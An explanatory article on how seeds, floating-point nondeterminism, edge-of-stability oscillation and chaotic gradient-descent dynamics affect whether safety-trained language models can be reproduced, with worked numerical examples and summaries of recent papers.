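# Chaotic optimizer dynamics and the reproducibility of alignment training

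## What do seeds, chaos and reproducibility mean in model training?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions of weights. They take in text and compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers set the weights through training, a long series of small corrections computed from data. Some of that training, usually called alignment or safety training, is meant to make the model behave as its developer intends, for instance by refusing to help someone build a weapon.

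Training the same model twice rarely produces the same weights. The two models may still behave alike, or they may differ on a minority of requests. The size of these differences matters for safety claims, because the evidence often comes from a single trained model. Their cause also matters, and it may partly be instability in the training procedure itself.

A run is one training of a model from start to finish, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness. The recipe is everything else a developer specifies about training: the data, the network's architecture, the update rule and its settings. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, makes the same distinction between recipe and seed.

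### How training changes the weights

The loss, L(w), measures how badly a network with weights w does on its training data. For a language model it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: a probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6. The gradient, ∇L(w), lists for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way:

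w ← w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate, which scales each update. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which equals 3, and the loss is w². The gradient is 2w = 6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76.

Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much compute, so developers make a noisy estimate from a mini-batch, a small group of examples that changes from step to step. Many also add momentum, which keeps a decaying sum of the current and past gradients, m ← βm + ∇L(w), and moves the weights by −ηm. Gradients that keep the same sign add up, while those that alternate in sign largely cancel.

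Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. If a weight's gradient stays nearly constant, this ratio is close to plus or minus 1, so the weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, whether the gradient is large or tiny. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes Adam as the dominant optimizer, or update method, for language models, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls its variant AdamW the standard choice. A newer optimizer, Muon, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the large models trained with it.

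### Pretraining and post-training

Language model training begins with pretraining. The weights start as random numbers, and the optimizer adjusts them to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related facts and dates, while Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

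That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example conversations with good answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Developers can train a second model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Alternatively, they can raise the probability of the better answer directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model generate answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as math problems, and makes the successful answers more likely.

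*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers published every stage. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the models can handle. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the 32-billion-weight model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, and the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Developers thus routinely repeat post-training, though with changed settings rather than only a changed seed, while repeating pretraining is expensive.

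Safety data can enter at any of these stages. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) apply the open Tülu 3 recipe to 150 small models and explain that it adds safety data during supervised fine-tuning.

### Where variation enters a run

Pretraining needs random initial weights. Random shuffling decides which examples share a mini-batch and in what order the batches come. Dropout, if used, adds more randomness by switching off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Reinforcement learning adds another source because the model trains on its own randomly sampled answers.

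A seed can fix all of these, but what it controls depends on the code. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the data order, a post-training seed set only the data order, and dropout was off. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the data order and the starting values of a small adapter, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used three seeds per setting, but the shuffling code didn't use the seed, so all three runs saw the data in the same order and the reported spread left out the effect of data order.

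Rounding is harder to control. A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number with about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighboring representable numbers lie 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers in different orders. Order can also matter in less extreme cases, and it can produce more than two totals. A short program in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero.

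The order varies because a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores. In some operations, the cores add their partial results to a shared total as they finish, and the order in which they finish changes between runs. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model typically uses no such operations when producing text. One common method of computing gradients for the model's attention layers does use them, so training is more exposed to this variation than ordinary use. Variation also comes from software that times several algorithms and picks the fastest, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026). *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of only 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Setting a seed does not control these differences. Engineers can remove them, but the computation then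 runs somewhat slower.

Variation between runs with identical code, data and seed is called nondeterminism. It can matter even when each rounding error is tiny. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with bit-for-bit identical starting weights. After the same safety training, the new models' refusals on individual prompts matched the original's only slightly more closely than did the refusals of models from a different seed.

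### Variation in training and variation in answers

A finished model has fixed weights but can still give different answers to the same prompt. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it draws a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

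Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of variation in four models of 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts under four temperatures and five sampling seeds. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of prompts changed category at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature 0 alone, the figure was still 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding and to inconsistency in the model that judged the answers. The seeds controlled only how answers were sampled, and no model was retrained, so the results describe four fixed sets of weights.

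A study of training variation has to limit this noise, or two copies of the same checkpoint would appear to differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used a fixed benchmark and greedy decoding, so the spread between scores came from training. That spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually reported for a score. Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt from each model, compared refusal rates, and corrected for the remaining sampling noise.

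### Chaos, oscillation and multiple end points

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a map that an optimizer applies repeatedly. The map takes the current weights and the random factors of one step, such as the mini-batch and the rounding, and returns the next weights. If all these factors are fixed at every step, the final weights depend only on the initial ones. One can then start two copies a tiny distance d₀ apart and measure the distance d(t) between them after t steps.

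The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which that distance changes per step:

λ = (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀), or equivalently d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

Strictly, the definition takes t to infinity and d₀ to zero, and it uses the direction in which distances grow fastest. Nearby trajectories separate if the exponent is positive and approach each other if it is negative.

An initial difference of 10⁻⁷ is roughly the relative precision of a 32-bit number. To reach 10⁻¹, it must grow by a factor of a million. At λ = 0.01, this takes ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,380 steps. The difference grows by only about 1% per step, doubling every 69 steps, but a training run can last many thousands of steps. Using higher precision to make the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays the same outcome by only about 690 steps.

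Chaos means bounded, deterministic dynamics with a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average. The rule x ← 2x separates nearby points exponentially but isn't chaotic, because x grows without bound. A process that receives fresh random noise at every step isn't deterministic, so it can scatter without being chaotic. Chaos amplifies existing differences but cannot create them, so it matters most for runs that share a seed and differ only through rounding. Runs with different initial weights are already far apart before the first step.

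Training can oscillate without being chaotic. With the loss w² and a learning rate of 1, each update turns w into −w, so a weight that starts at 3 jumps between 3 and −3 forever. A second weight that starts at 3.001 always stays 0.001 away from the first, so the exponent is zero. The learning rate at which such oscillation begins depends on sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

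A tiny difference can also decide the outcome without chaos, because training can have more than one end point. The loss (w² − 1)²/4 has its minimum value of zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that starts at +10⁻⁷ ends at 1, and one that starts at −10⁻⁷ ends at −1. Near zero, the distance between the two weights grows by 1% per step, almost exactly as in the worked case above. But this growth is temporary. Once a weight has settled near 1, its distance from any other nearby weight shrinks by about 2% per step, so the long-run exponent is negative. Each end point has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it, and the two weights started on opposite sides of a boundary between basins.

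For this reason, showing that small changes lead to different networks does not establish chaos. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training makes two runs diverge. They call this early phase "chaotic", although the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially over training. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, use the word for rounding errors that grow from layer to layer while a finished model processes a prompt. Because no training takes place, their result does not bear directly on whether training is chaotic.

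### Three standards of reproducibility

The strictest standard is bitwise reproducibility, which means that a repeated run yields exactly the same weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) takes this standard from software engineering, where a "reproducible build" lets anyone compile published source code and get the same program bit for bit. For a trained model, the inputs to match include the code, data, settings, seed, software versions and hardware. Where exact repetition is infeasible at scale, Hatta proposes that developers state in advance how much numerical difference they allow and which statistical test they will use to check whether a rerun falls within that limit.

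Behavioral reproducibility is a weaker requirement, and it has two forms. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the model from run i refuses prompt x. Two runs agree on average if the mean of pᵢ(x) over a set of prompts is nearly the same for both. They agree prompt by prompt if pᵢ(x) is nearly the same for each x. Prompt-by-prompt agreement implies agreement on average, but not the reverse. Suppose two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts. They could fail on the same ten and behave identically on the test, or fail on two sets of ten with no overlap and disagree on 20 prompts, a churn of 20%. Both models' average refusal rate is 90% in either case.

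Repeated training runs can match in average performance but differ in their weights or in their outputs on particular inputs. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), reruns of several small language models with the same nominal seed ended with losses on held-out text that differed by at most 0.0029, so the weights were not identical, but average performance was almost unchanged. Jordan trained 60,000 networks by one recipe on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and most of this spread came from the limited size of the test set. Yet only 36.2% of the networks classified one particular photograph correctly, so if two networks were picked at random, there would be a 46% chance that exactly one of them got it right. These networks were image classifiers, so the variation in language models'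 refusals would have to be measured separately.

Each standard supports a different kind of claim about safety training. If a developer states that a released model came from a particular recipe, including its safety data, bitwise reproducibility would let an outsider repeat the run and compare the weights. Without it, a mismatch could mean either a false statement or harmless rounding. A claim that a recipe produces models that refuse 99% of harmful requests is about average behavior, so it needs evidence from several runs, since a single model might be unusually good or bad. Prompt-by-prompt agreement matters when testers search one model for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals, and the developer then trains a replacement with the same recipe. The replacement may refuse just as often overall but comply with requests the tested model refused, so the list of known failures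 would no longer describe the model in use.

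## Why does gradient descent oscillate at ordinary learning rates?

Gradient descent moves the weights downhill, but a step that is too long lands on the opposite slope. Where the loss curves more sharply, a shorter step is enough to overshoot.

### The threshold on a quadratic loss

Take a loss with one weight, L(x) = ½λx², which has its minimum at x = 0. The constant λ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as x changes. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

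x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error, the distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, and it grows once the factor falls below −1, which happens when λ is larger than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Error after 20 steps, starting from 1 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
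| 50 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | shrinks from one side |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.12 | changes sign each step, shrinks |
| 200 | −1 | 1 | changes sign each step forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | 6.7 | changes sign each step, grows |

The loss w² has a curvature of 2. At a learning rate of 1, the threshold is also 2, so the weight in the earlier example jumped between 3 and −3 without settling or diverging.

A network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, are directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. On a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector follows the one-weight rule independently. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures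 of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, and both errors shrink. At 0.11 it is 18.2, so the error in the first direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step while the other still shrinks. A single unstable direction makes the whole process diverge, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

### Networks sharpen until they reach the threshold

The sharpness of a neural network rises as it trains, so a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η at the start may not keep it there.

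Cohen and colleagues measured this under full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 1/300, where the threshold is 600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then climbed for the rest of training without reaching the threshold. They call this climb progressive sharpening.

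At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, each swing larger than the last, as the quadratic predicts. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200, the loss spiked. It then came back down, whereas on a true quadratic it would have risen without limit. After that the loss continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

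The same pattern appeared in eleven small networks with different layers and activation functions, under two different losses, and in larger models: a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on the WikiText-2 text collection, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In another experiment, training reached the edge at a learning rate of 2/200, and the team then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped near the new threshold of 300, so the larger learning rate had been holding it down.

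Avoiding the edge is possible but slow. For a VGG image network, Cohen and colleagues approximated the path that training would take with infinitely small steps, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along it. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about one-fiftieth as many. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1/sharpness, a traditional rule that guarantees a falling loss, but training was clearly slower than with a fixed learning rate based on the initial sharpness.

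Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that language models also use, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. The precise 2/η rule holds only for full-batch training. With mini-batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches still steer training toward flatter regions. Researchers have not fully explained why networks sharpen.

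### Why training does not blow up

Unlike a quadratic, a network's loss has curvature that changes from place to place, and its third-order term describes that change. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, used this term to explain why training at the edge of stability does not diverge.

A loss with two weights, x and s, is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − as

For any fixed s, this is the quadratic from before with curvature s, so s plays the part of the sharpness. The term −as, with a positive, makes the loss fall as s rises and so stands in for progressive sharpening. The term ½sx² is third-order because it multiplies three weights together (s, x and x again). Gradient descent on this loss gives

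x ← (1 − ηs)x

s ← s + η(a − x²/2)

Apart from notation and one constant, these are the simplified equations that Damian and colleagues derive for a general loss. Let η = 0.01 and a = 10, so that the threshold is again 200. Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, s rises by about 0.1 per step.
2. Once s passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When x is more than about 4.5 away from zero, x²/2 exceeds a and s starts to fall. At x = 10 it falls by 0.4 per step.
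4. When s drops below 200, x shrinks again. Eventually x²/2 is smaller than a, and s resumes its climb.

Step 3 works because the pull along x nearly cancels over two steps, while the pull on s accumulates. The pull along x reverses with every swing, but the pull on s depends on x², which is the same at 10 and −10, so it pushes toward lower curvature on both sides.

Damian and colleagues point out that the equations can be rewritten as the classic predator-prey model, with the sharpness as prey and the oscillation as predator. The sharpness grows while the oscillation is small. The oscillation then grows and reduces the sharpness, and both collapse before the cycle restarts. They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. These conditions include that progressive sharpening is taking place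 and that only one direction is unstable at a time.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum raises the threshold because successive swings partly cancel. Many optimizers keep momentum as a running average, m ← βm + (1 − β)∇L(w). Suppose the gradient along some direction alternates between +g and −g. Then m alternates too, but its size is only g(1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.9 this is g/19. A steady gradient passes through at full strength, while an alternating one produces steps 19 times smaller, so the curvature can be 19 times higher before the swings grow. The threshold becomes

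(2/η) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

or 38/η at β = 0.9. If momentum is a running sum instead, without the factor 1 − β, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with this second form and found that the sharpness rose to the predicted value and leveled off there.

Adam uses the same kind of running average but divides each weight's step by √ν, where ν is its average of squared gradients. Its stability therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are √ν plus a tiny constant. For a single weight, this is the curvature divided by √ν. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, give the threshold as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting, and credit the result to experiments that Cohen and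 other coauthors published in 2022. At β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is again 38/η.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, the threshold is 380,000. Preconditioned curvature can exceed this because it is the curvature divided by the typical gradient, which is often small. For example, a weight with a curvature of 100 and a typical gradient of 0.001 has a preconditioned curvature of 100,000, which is below the threshold. If the gradient shrinks to 0.0002 as training proceeds, the preconditioned curvature rises to 500,000, and the weight becomes unstable even though its curvature has not changed.

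Adam has a second way to return to stability. As the oscillations grow, the gradients grow too, which raises ν and shortens the steps. The ordinary sharpness can therefore keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays near its threshold. Regis and Chewi suggest that the higher threshold and this second mechanism may explain why Adam tolerates such a wide range of settings.

### A predictable path through the oscillations

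Oscillation does not imply that the outcome of training is uncertain. If two runs on the two-weight loss are identical except that x starts at +10⁻⁸ in one and −10⁻⁸ in the other, the swings magnify this difference once s passes the threshold, until the runs are several units apart. But s depends only on x², so it follows exactly the same path in both runs. They differ only in which side of the valley each one is on at a given step.

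A real network's loss is not so neatly symmetric. Still, the average path may be predictable even if the individual swings are not. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived a differential equation for that average path, which they call the central flow. They split the weights into a slowly moving average w̄ and a swing of size x along the sharpest direction. Averaged over the swings, the part of the gradient proportional to x cancels, and the part proportional to x² remains:

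dw̄/dt = −η[∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)]

Time is measured in training steps, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the average of x². The last term pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. Without it, the equation would describe gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are very small.

The sharpness stays near 2/η in real training, so Cohen and colleagues set σ² to the one value at which the downward push exactly offsets progressive sharpening. In the two-weight example, σ² = 2a = 20, so a typical swing is about 4.5, the size at which s stopped rising. When several directions are unstable at once, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small constrained problem at every step.

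The team ran real optimizers and their central flows from the same initial weights. They tested three image architectures on a subset of CIFAR-10 and three sequence architectures, including a Transformer, on an artificial sorting task. In one image network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold around step 2,900, and a second direction became unstable around step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but kept moving further from gradient flow. Across the experiments, the networks' predictions under the central flow generally matched those of the real runs. The central flow also gave the correct average size of the swings in each unstable direction, although the swings themselves looked erratic.

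The central flow also explains the uneven loss curve. The loss never rises along the flow, but the actual loss is higher by about σ²/η on average, because the weights oscillate between the walls of the valley while their average follows its floor. The observed loss curve is therefore the flow's smooth decline plus a changing amount of extra loss from the oscillations.

This is good evidence that oscillation and predictability can coexist, but it concerns only the average path. The same paper describes the exact swings as highly sensitive to initial conditions even with one unstable direction, and as often chaotic with several. Damian and colleagues call the dynamics "far from being chaotic", but their analysis covers only a single unstable direction. According to Cohen and colleagues, it is more common for several directions to be unstable at once.

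### Rod flow and edge flow

The central flow assumes that the sharpness stays at 2/η, and this determines how large the oscillations must be. Later models include a separate equation for how the oscillations grow and shrink, so the stabilization is a result of the model rather than an assumption.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Each end jumps around, but the rod's midpoint and length change slowly enough for a differential equation to describe. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. For gradient descent this is an exact identity, so the model needs no third-order approximation, and it takes less compute than the central flow. On three small networks, rod flow matched real training more closely than the central flow in one case and somewhat less closely in the other two. The comparison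 began only after gradient descent had passed through the turbulent first stage of the edge of stability.

That first stage is where Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, found a weakness in rod flow: it did not reproduce stabilization at the onset. Marion's alternative has separate equations for the center of the swings, their direction and their size. The size x follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where one step of gradient descent takes η units of time. Because the swings start small and need time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, less and less each time. Real training has the same overshoot. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η and therefore misses it.

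Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later connected the two older models. Their starting point is a function of two sets of weights, w and w′:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting the function's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent from w to w′. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. Both conditions hold only where training stands still or alternates between two points, so the function's critical points include these oscillations, just as the critical points of the loss are where training stands still.

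Both flows follow from this function. Training at the edge has three time scales: the change of sign at every step, the slower growth and decay of the swings, and the still slower drift of the average. Rod flow averages over only the first, while the central flow averages over the first two, which explains why it shows no overshoot. The new derivation also fixed rod flow's failure at the onset and produced central flows for momentum and Adam, which the 2024 paper lacked. On a small network trained with AdamW at β₁ = 0.9, both flows followed the real run more closely than a smooth flow without oscillation did.

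The same work found that rounding makes real gradient descent stabilize earlier than the equations without noise predict. While the sharpness is below the threshold, the swings should shrink exponentially toward zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding disturbs the weights slightly every time the computer stores them, by about 10⁻⁸ in these experiments. When the sharpness crosses the threshold, the swings grow from that level instead of from a much smaller one. On the quadratic with a curvature of 210, for example, a swing takes about 170 steps to grow from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1, but about 360 steps if it starts from 10⁻¹⁶. Regis and Chewi had to add a minimum swing size to their equations to get the timing right.

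Marion also found this sensitivity when small errors in solving the edge flow equations noticeably shifted the timing of the oscillations. Rounding can therefore affect when a run oscillates and how widely. Marion believes that such shifts matter little for what the network learns overall, but presents this as an opinion, not a measured result.

### Where the approximations fail

All of these models describe full-batch training. Mini-batch training also perturbs the weights randomly, and Cohen and colleagues say it is not clear that any fixed smooth path exists for the weights to oscillate around. They suggest an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs even if it could not predict the weights.

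In full-batch training, the central flow is less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. It is also less accurate in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. Very large spikes in the gradient can push the real run off the predicted path, and Regis and Chewi report the same problem for rod flow. Their version of rod flow for Adam worked less well at high momentum, possibly because the weights then repeat every four steps instead of every two.

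The evidence for a predictable average path is weakest for training on mini-batches with cross-entropy, which is how language models are trained. The team could also test central flows only on small networks and datasets, because calculating them takes so much computing power. They expect the flows to hold for larger ones, because the edge of stability looks much the same in small and large experiments.

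The central flow fails most consistently when the learning rate is high. For every optimizer that Cohen and colleagues studied in the 2024 paper, the real path departed further from the central flow as the learning rate increased. At very high learning rates, the real run sometimes diverged partway through, which the central flow never did. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a corrected equation could follow training there, or whether the real path is too chaotic for any smooth curve to follow.

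## When do the oscillations become chaotic?

Gradient descent cannot be chaotic on a quadratic loss. Each step multiplies the difference between two runs by fixed factors, so the difference can keep growing only if the weights in at least one run grow without bound. Chaos requires a loss whose curvature varies with the weights, but it can occur even when there is only one weight.

### Period-doubling in one weight

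An example is the earlier loss with end points at 1 and −1, L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4. Its gradient is x³ − x, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 + η)x − ηx³

Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of this rule, 1 + η − 3ηx². At both minima the slope is 1 − 2η, which stays between −1 and 1 when η is below 1. The curvature of the loss, or sharpness, is 3x² − 1, which equals 2 at the minima. The minima therefore lose stability at η = 1, where the sharpness equals 2/η.

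Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what happens on either side of this threshold:

| Learning rate η | What a typical bounded run does |
|---|---|
| below 0.828 | converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | converges, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | cycles through 4 values, then 8, 16 and so on |
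| 1.302 to 2 | moves chaotically, except in narrow ranges with stable cycles |
| above 2 | almost always diverges |

Just above η = 1, the weight jumps back and forth across one minimum. The two values it visits are

x± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

At η = 1.1, the run alternates between 1.116 and 0.815. The curvature is 2.74 at the first point, above the threshold 2/η = 1.82, and 0.99 at the second, below it. A step from the first point therefore magnifies a small error, and the next step shrinks it. Over both steps the error changes by a factor of 9 − 2(1 + η)², which is 0.18 here, so two nearby runs approach each other while both keep oscillating. The Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln 0.18, or about −0.86 per step.

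As η rises, this factor falls, reaching −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The two-value cycle then loses stability as the minimum did, and a cycle of four values replaces it, then one of eight, and so on. Each doubling occurs after a smaller increase in the learning rate than the last, and infinitely many occur below η ≈ 1.3023. This sequence, called period-doubling, is a common route to chaos. The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. Hofmann points out that the rule is a rescaled version of a cubic map from population biology and dynamical systems theory.

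Up to η ≈ 1.598, a chaotic run that starts near one minimum stays on that side of zero. Above this value it can cross between the two sides.

### Two runs that start a millionth apart

At η = 2 the exponent has an exact value. The rule becomes x ← 3x − 2x³, and bounded runs stay between −√2 and √2. Writing the weight as x = √2 cos θ and using the identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ gives

√2 cos θ ← −√2 cos 3θ

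Apart from the sign, each step triples the angle, so it also triples any small difference between two angles. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10. The weight stays bounded because the cosine repeats every full turn. Chaos generally combines stretching, which enlarges small differences, with folding, which maps the stretched interval back onto itself.

Two runs with starting weights of 0.5 and 0.500001 separate as follows:

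| Step | First run | Second run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500000 | 0.500001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | −1.187264 | −1.187311 | 0.000047 |
| 8 | 1.1688 | 1.1648 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.8782 | 0.9268 | 0.049 |
| 12 | −0.3543 | 0.2093 | 0.56 |
| 13 | −0.9739 | 0.6095 | 1.58 |
| 14 | −1.0742 | 1.3756 | 2.45 |

Tripling one millionth twelve times gives 0.53, close to the actual distance of 0.56. The distance cannot keep tripling after that, because two points in this interval are never more than 2.83 apart.

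### Unpredictable end points without lasting chaos

Below η = 1, almost every run that stays bounded settles at a minimum, so its long-run exponent is not positive. It can still be hard to predict which minimum the run will reach. In the one-weight example, training converges from nearly every start with |x| < √(1 + 2/η). At η = 0.5, this bound is √5 ≈ 2.2361. Runs that start at 2.2, 2.23 and 2.235 end at 1, −1 and 1 respectively, and a run that starts at 2.24 diverges.

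Close to the edge, each step changes the sign of the weight and multiplies its distance from the edge by about six. A weight that starts six times closer therefore changes sign one more time and ends at the opposite minimum. The two outcomes alternate infinitely often as the starting point approaches the edge.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved a much stronger version of this for matrix factorization, the problem of finding matrices whose product equals a given target. In their simplest case, two vectors u and v must have the inner product y:

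L(u, v) = ½(uᵀv − y)²

If y = 1 and u and v are single numbers that start out equal, both follow the one-weight rule exactly. For general vectors, the critical learning rate is

η* = min{1/|y|, 8/(s + √(s² − 16y(uᵀv − y)))}

where s = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² at the start. Almost every start leads to a global minimum when the learning rate is below η*, and to no minimum when it is above. For u = v = 2.2 and y = 1, the formula gives 0.52, so the learning rate of 0.5 in the example was only just small enough.

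Allowing u and v to differ adds infinitely many minima. With y = 1, both (1, 1) and (2, ½) are minima. Sharpness at a minimum equals ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which is 2 for the first and 4.25 for the second. Liang and Montúfar show that any ball around a point on the edge of the convergence region, however small, contains starting points that lead to minima with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle point at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

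Some of those starts are so rare that a random draw would never hit them. Even without them, the sharpness of the final minimum has a positive probability of falling in any interval between the lowest possible value and 2/η. Measuring the starting weights more precisely does not narrow this range, as long as the remaining uncertainty includes part of the edge.

Liang and Montúfar also prove that the topological entropy of gradient descent on this problem is at least ln 3. Roughly, this means the number of distinguishable N-step trajectories grows at least as fast as 3^N. Positive topological entropy is a standard sign of chaos, but it counts all trajectories, however rare. At the learning rates covered by the proof, almost every start inside the convergence region still ends at a minimum, so a typical run is not chaotic in the sense of having a positive long-run exponent. It may behave chaotically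 for a while near the edge and then settle.

### Fractal boundaries

Without regularization, a common penalty on large weights, the boundary between convergence and divergence is smooth apart from sets of zero volume. Liang and Montúfar show that adding the penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) makes this boundary fractal. When they reduce the problem to two coordinates, uᵀv and ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself.

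For one example, they estimated the boundary's dimension as 1.249, between 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. The number of squares of side ε needed to cover such a boundary grows like ε^(−1.249), so their total area shrinks like ε^0.751. If the starting point is known only to within ε, their total area is roughly the area in which the outcome is uncertain. Knowing the starting point ten times more precisely shrinks that area by a factor of about 5.6, compared with 10 for a smooth boundary.

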